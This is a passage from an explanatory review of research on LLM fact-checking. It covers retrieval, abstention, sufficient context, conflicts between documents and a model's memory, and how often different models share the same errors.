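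Wikipedia was much easier to search. The annotators' evidence reached the model for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, and the system made 27 errors on these claims with either collection. The full collection did the most harm on the 65 Wikipedia claims that the table omits. The system correctly reported that it had too little evidence for 49 of them with the tiny collection, but for only 14 with the full one. When it had more pages on related subjects, it usually gave a verdict. The researchers did not check whether any of those verdicts were well supported.

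A single search can also miss a fact that depends on several pages. To check that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France, a system may need one page that names the founder, another that names the town where she was born, and a third that places that town in France. The third page may not mention Acme or its founder. Pavlíček and colleagues tried letting the model decide what to search for next, an approach they call search control.

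In one method, the model read the first results and asked for whatever was missing. In another, it planned up to three questions in advance. With the full collection, each method recovered all the evidence for at most three more claims in each of the three sets, and neither clearly improved accuracy in the first runs. In a repeat run with less random variation, the first method improved accuracy by one to four points. A third method let the model choose every search and decide which passages to keep. The passages it kept included all the evidence for fewer claims than the results of a single search did. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the single search, although it called the model about nine times per claim instead of once.

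These results come from one small model, and the researchers had used the original 293 claims while developing the system. A larger model might search better, but better searching could not have prevented most of the errors with the tiny collection, because the model already had all the annotators' evidence in 56 of the 62 cases.

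## How a model reads evidence and reaches a verdict

A model can find the right page and still misread it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a 2026 comparison, replaced retrieved documents with evidence that human annotators had chosen, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The remaining errors arose after the search. If two models misread the same page in the same way, giving both of them that page will not make their verdicts independent.

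### From passages to a verdict

Suppose a search about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award returns a page on Michio Sugeno. The model has to judge whether the page is relevant, that is, about the right person and award, and whether it is sufficient. A page that lists the award without a year is relevant but does not show who won in 2010. If the page gives the year, the model has to decide whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and then answer or abstain.

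In the search system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the model marks passages as supporting or refuting the claim, estimates how much of the claim they cover, and gives a verdict, all in one reply. A program then checks that the parts of the reply are consistent. For example, a verdict of "supported" needs at least one passage that the model marked as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict fails a check, the program changes it to "not enough information".

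One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The model identified this sentence as refuting the claim, both in its reasoning and in its label, but then gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". A user would have seen an abstention, even though the search had worked and the model had interpreted the sentence correctly.

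With the tiny collections, the system abstained on 34 claims that annotators had judged true or false. For 33 of them, the model had received all the annotators' evidence. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and the program's checks changed its verdict to an abstention on the other 18. On real-world claims, these checks lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, slightly less than the system would have scored by calling every claim false. A system that has documents can therefore abstain because a page is missing, because the model reads the evidence cautiously, or because a programmed rule overrides the model's verdict.

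### How documents change confidence

In 2022, researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models to estimate their own knowledge. They also tested how a document changes such estimates. They asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. From the question alone, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%.

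On TriviaQA, giving the model articles to read raised its average confidence, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them. This was an early sign that a model's confidence can reflect what it has just read as well as what it remembers. In a related test on mathematics problems, incorrect hints also raised the model's confidence, though less than correct hints did.

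If documents raise confidence, models should abstain less. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found this in three models of the time.

| Model | Abstentions without documents | Abstentions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Without documents, Gemini abstained on every question, including the 84.1% on which Claude abstained. With documents, both models abstained on at most 18.6% of questions. Retrieval greatly reduced their shared abstentions, but some of the new answers were wrong.

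### When the evidence is insufficient

Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if some answer to the question would be plausible given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a page that gives a false birthplace still counts as sufficient for a question about birthplace. This lets a system check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

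The models often answered wrongly even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they answered wrongly more often than they abstained, but they still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. The researchers think the models got these right mostly because they already knew the answers. Making a model abstain whenever the context was insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence worked better, and raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

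Those correct answers are still a problem for a user who wants an independent check, because a model that fills gaps in the document from memory also brings in any false beliefs it shares with the model it is checking.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this stage without any search. They gave every model the same passages, usually eight, for each of 300 real-world claims. Some passages held the annotators' evidence, and the rest came from the evidence for other claims on similar topics. They then replaced the annotators' evidence with more passages about other claims. A model that relied only on relevant evidence should then have abstained on nearly every claim.

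A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the annotators'. A 27-billion-parameter version reached a verdict on 21, and 17 matched. The models may have remembered the answers, or the other passages may have contained useful information, so these verdicts can't all be counted as errors. The larger Qwen model abstained more often, whereas Joren and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer when they should have abstained. Model size is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles missing evidence.

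Models also detect some omissions less reliably than others. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted words and phrases from evidence and tested whether three older language models detected that the evidence no longer settled the claim. The models did so 63% of the time when the missing detail was part of a date, but only 21% when it was an adverb. If newer models have similar weaknesses, two of them could easily miss the same omission.

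### When a document contradicts memory

A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for a poet may later read a page that gives the right one. How often a model keeps its remembered answer in such cases varies enormously between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them:

- When researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time.
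- When researchers wrote fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, models followed the passages 96% of the time.
- When models had 50 to 100 passages to read, they fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time.

The paper attributes the difference between the passages with swapped names and the fluent passages to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one altered name may contain other details that no longer fit, which gives a model some evidence that the passage is unreliable.

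Current models can also rely too much on a document. According to the same paper, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for knowledge stored in its weights, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A model that has learned a person's correct birthplace might therefore fail to give it when a well-written page in the prompt states an invented one.

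Whether a model accepts a document also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute. These traits predicted acceptance better than a fact's popularity did. Research on the inner workings of models doesn't give a simpler rule. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Some heads switched from favouring the document to favouring memory when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

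These results are fairly encouraging for gaps in knowledge that models share. A model that abstains because it cannot recall a poet's birthplace has no strong memory to conflict with a page that states the birthplace. Shared false beliefs are harder to correct, because two models that learned the same mistake might both reject the same accurate page.

*Judging Against the Reference*, a 2026 study, examines models that grade answers when their own beliefs conflict with the official answer. A grader that shares a false belief with the models it is grading might mark their mistake as correct, which would affect how researchers measure shared errors.

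### Whether different models misread the same documents

The experiment with fixed passages is a good test of shared misreading because no model could find better evidence than another. The four models performed as follows with the annotators' evidence included.

| Model | Correct verdicts (of 300) | "Not enough information" | Accuracy of other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 75% |
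| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 218 | 72% |

The models differed much more in how often they abstained than in how accurate their other verdicts were. The larger Qwen model and Gemma come from different developers but made many of the same mistakes. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Cohen's kappa, measuring their agreement on which claims they got right, was 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the two Qwen models. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared the smaller Qwen model with a majority vote of five of its own readings, kappa was still only 0.83.

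Most of the mistakes that the larger Qwen model and Gemma shared were unnecessary abstentions. Annotators gave 255 of the claims a verdict other than "not enough information." Qwen abstained on 113 of these and Gemma on 103. The published counts imply that both abstained on at least 87, compared with about 46 if their abstentions had been independent. This is direct evidence that models abstain on the same questions, though here they were judging documents rather than recalling facts. Some of the overlap must come from claims whose evidence was hard to interpret.

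One claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The larger Qwen model and Gemma abstained. The larger Qwen model's stated reason was that no passage linked those names to the event. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so these two models may have followed it more literally than the annotators did. A different prompt might have produced fewer shared abstentions, especially since the researchers had developed this one with the smaller Qwen model.

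Other research suggests that strong models can read the same evidence quite differently. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

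This difference in strictness may explain much of the low overlap. A strict model usually errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so their mistakes fall on different items. The larger Qwen model and Gemma were about equally strict, and their mistakes overlapped. The overlap figures are also hard to interpret without the models' error rates, because models that rarely err would have a low overlap by chance.

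### The six-laboratory audit

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Questions typically required facts from several documents, such as an investment mandate and a monthly report. The models were right 83% to 89% of the time when given only the documents that contained the answer. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 81% when the same documents were mixed into a larger folder.

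In the buried condition, the average correlation between the models' results was 0.43. Of the questions that any of the six models failed, 47% were failed by at least four. Sánchez warns that the size of this apparently strong dependence varies with the grader. The original grading program looked for particular wordings and could reject "$8.4M" when the official answer was "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of questions failed by at least four models fell to 14%.

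The six models would count as about 1.9 independent models with the original grades and 2.9 with the revised ones, under the formula for the effective number of models. Sánchez does not draw this conclusion, because the audit has no baseline for how much overlap question difficulty would produce.

A grading error can make several models fail the same question. The official answer to one question included a detail that the question did not ask for. Three models happened to supply it in some of their answers. The other three never did, so the grading program marked them wrong every time.

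The models also searched the folder themselves, so some shared failures may have come from missing the same document instead of misreading it. None of them abstained, and the audit gave no credit for abstaining. The audit therefore shows that models from different laboratories tend to fail together on documents, but it doesn't show how strong that tendency is, at which stage they fail, or whether they would abstain on the same questions.

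### Keeping a check independent

Asking for exact quotations makes a verdict easier to check. In another part of the fixed-passage experiment, two model roles proposed quotations for or against each claim, and a program checked that they appeared in the passages. A third role, the auditor, judged what each quotation established without seeing which side it was meant to support. The program then derived a verdict from the quotations that passed, or abstained if none did.

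This procedure rejected most irrelevant evidence. Auditors accepted about half of the proposed findings in the main test, but only 8% to 12% when the researchers withheld the annotators' evidence. Even so, the procedure's verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, about as often as those of the better single models.

A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage came from an unrelated news story that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The auditor treated the passage as evidence that the claim came from a prank site, and the procedure rejected the claim. A program can confirm that a quotation exists, but someone still has to check what it is about. Sánchez similarly distinguishes a citation, which is only a model's output, from a "receipt", which another person can verify against a stored file.

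When the larger Qwen model proposed the quotations, replacing its own auditor with Gemma, a model from another developer, did not reduce how much the verdicts depended on the errors the larger model made when judging alone. Using the smaller, more decisive Qwen model as auditor did reduce that dependence. A developer choosing an auditor should therefore measure how the auditor's mistakes differ from the first model's on similar documents, rather than rely on which company built it.

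Independent sources matter for a similar reason, because pages copied from one source are only one piece of evidence. Yet a large number of passages usually sways a model, as the experiment with 50 to 100 passages showed. A checker should trace pages to their original source where it can, and count sources instead of pages. Literature searches found no experiment that measured how much this improves a model's verdicts.

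The search query should also leave out the first model's answer, because a wrong name will skew the results towards pages about the wrong person. The evidence for this precaution is also indirect. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposers' conclusions from the auditor, citing research in which an earlier score in the prompt shifted a model's judgement towards that score, even when the model was told to ignore it.

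Finally, a system should report "insufficient evidence" separately from "false". On the fixed passages, the larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" for 59 of the 105 claims that annotators had judged true. Treating those answers as "false" would have meant rejecting more than half of the true claims. The boundary can be difficult even for people, and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found ambiguous labels between the two categories in all four of its datasets. Still, the distinction is useful because a user who learns that the evidence is insufficient can look for another document, but would have no reason to if the system reported only "false".
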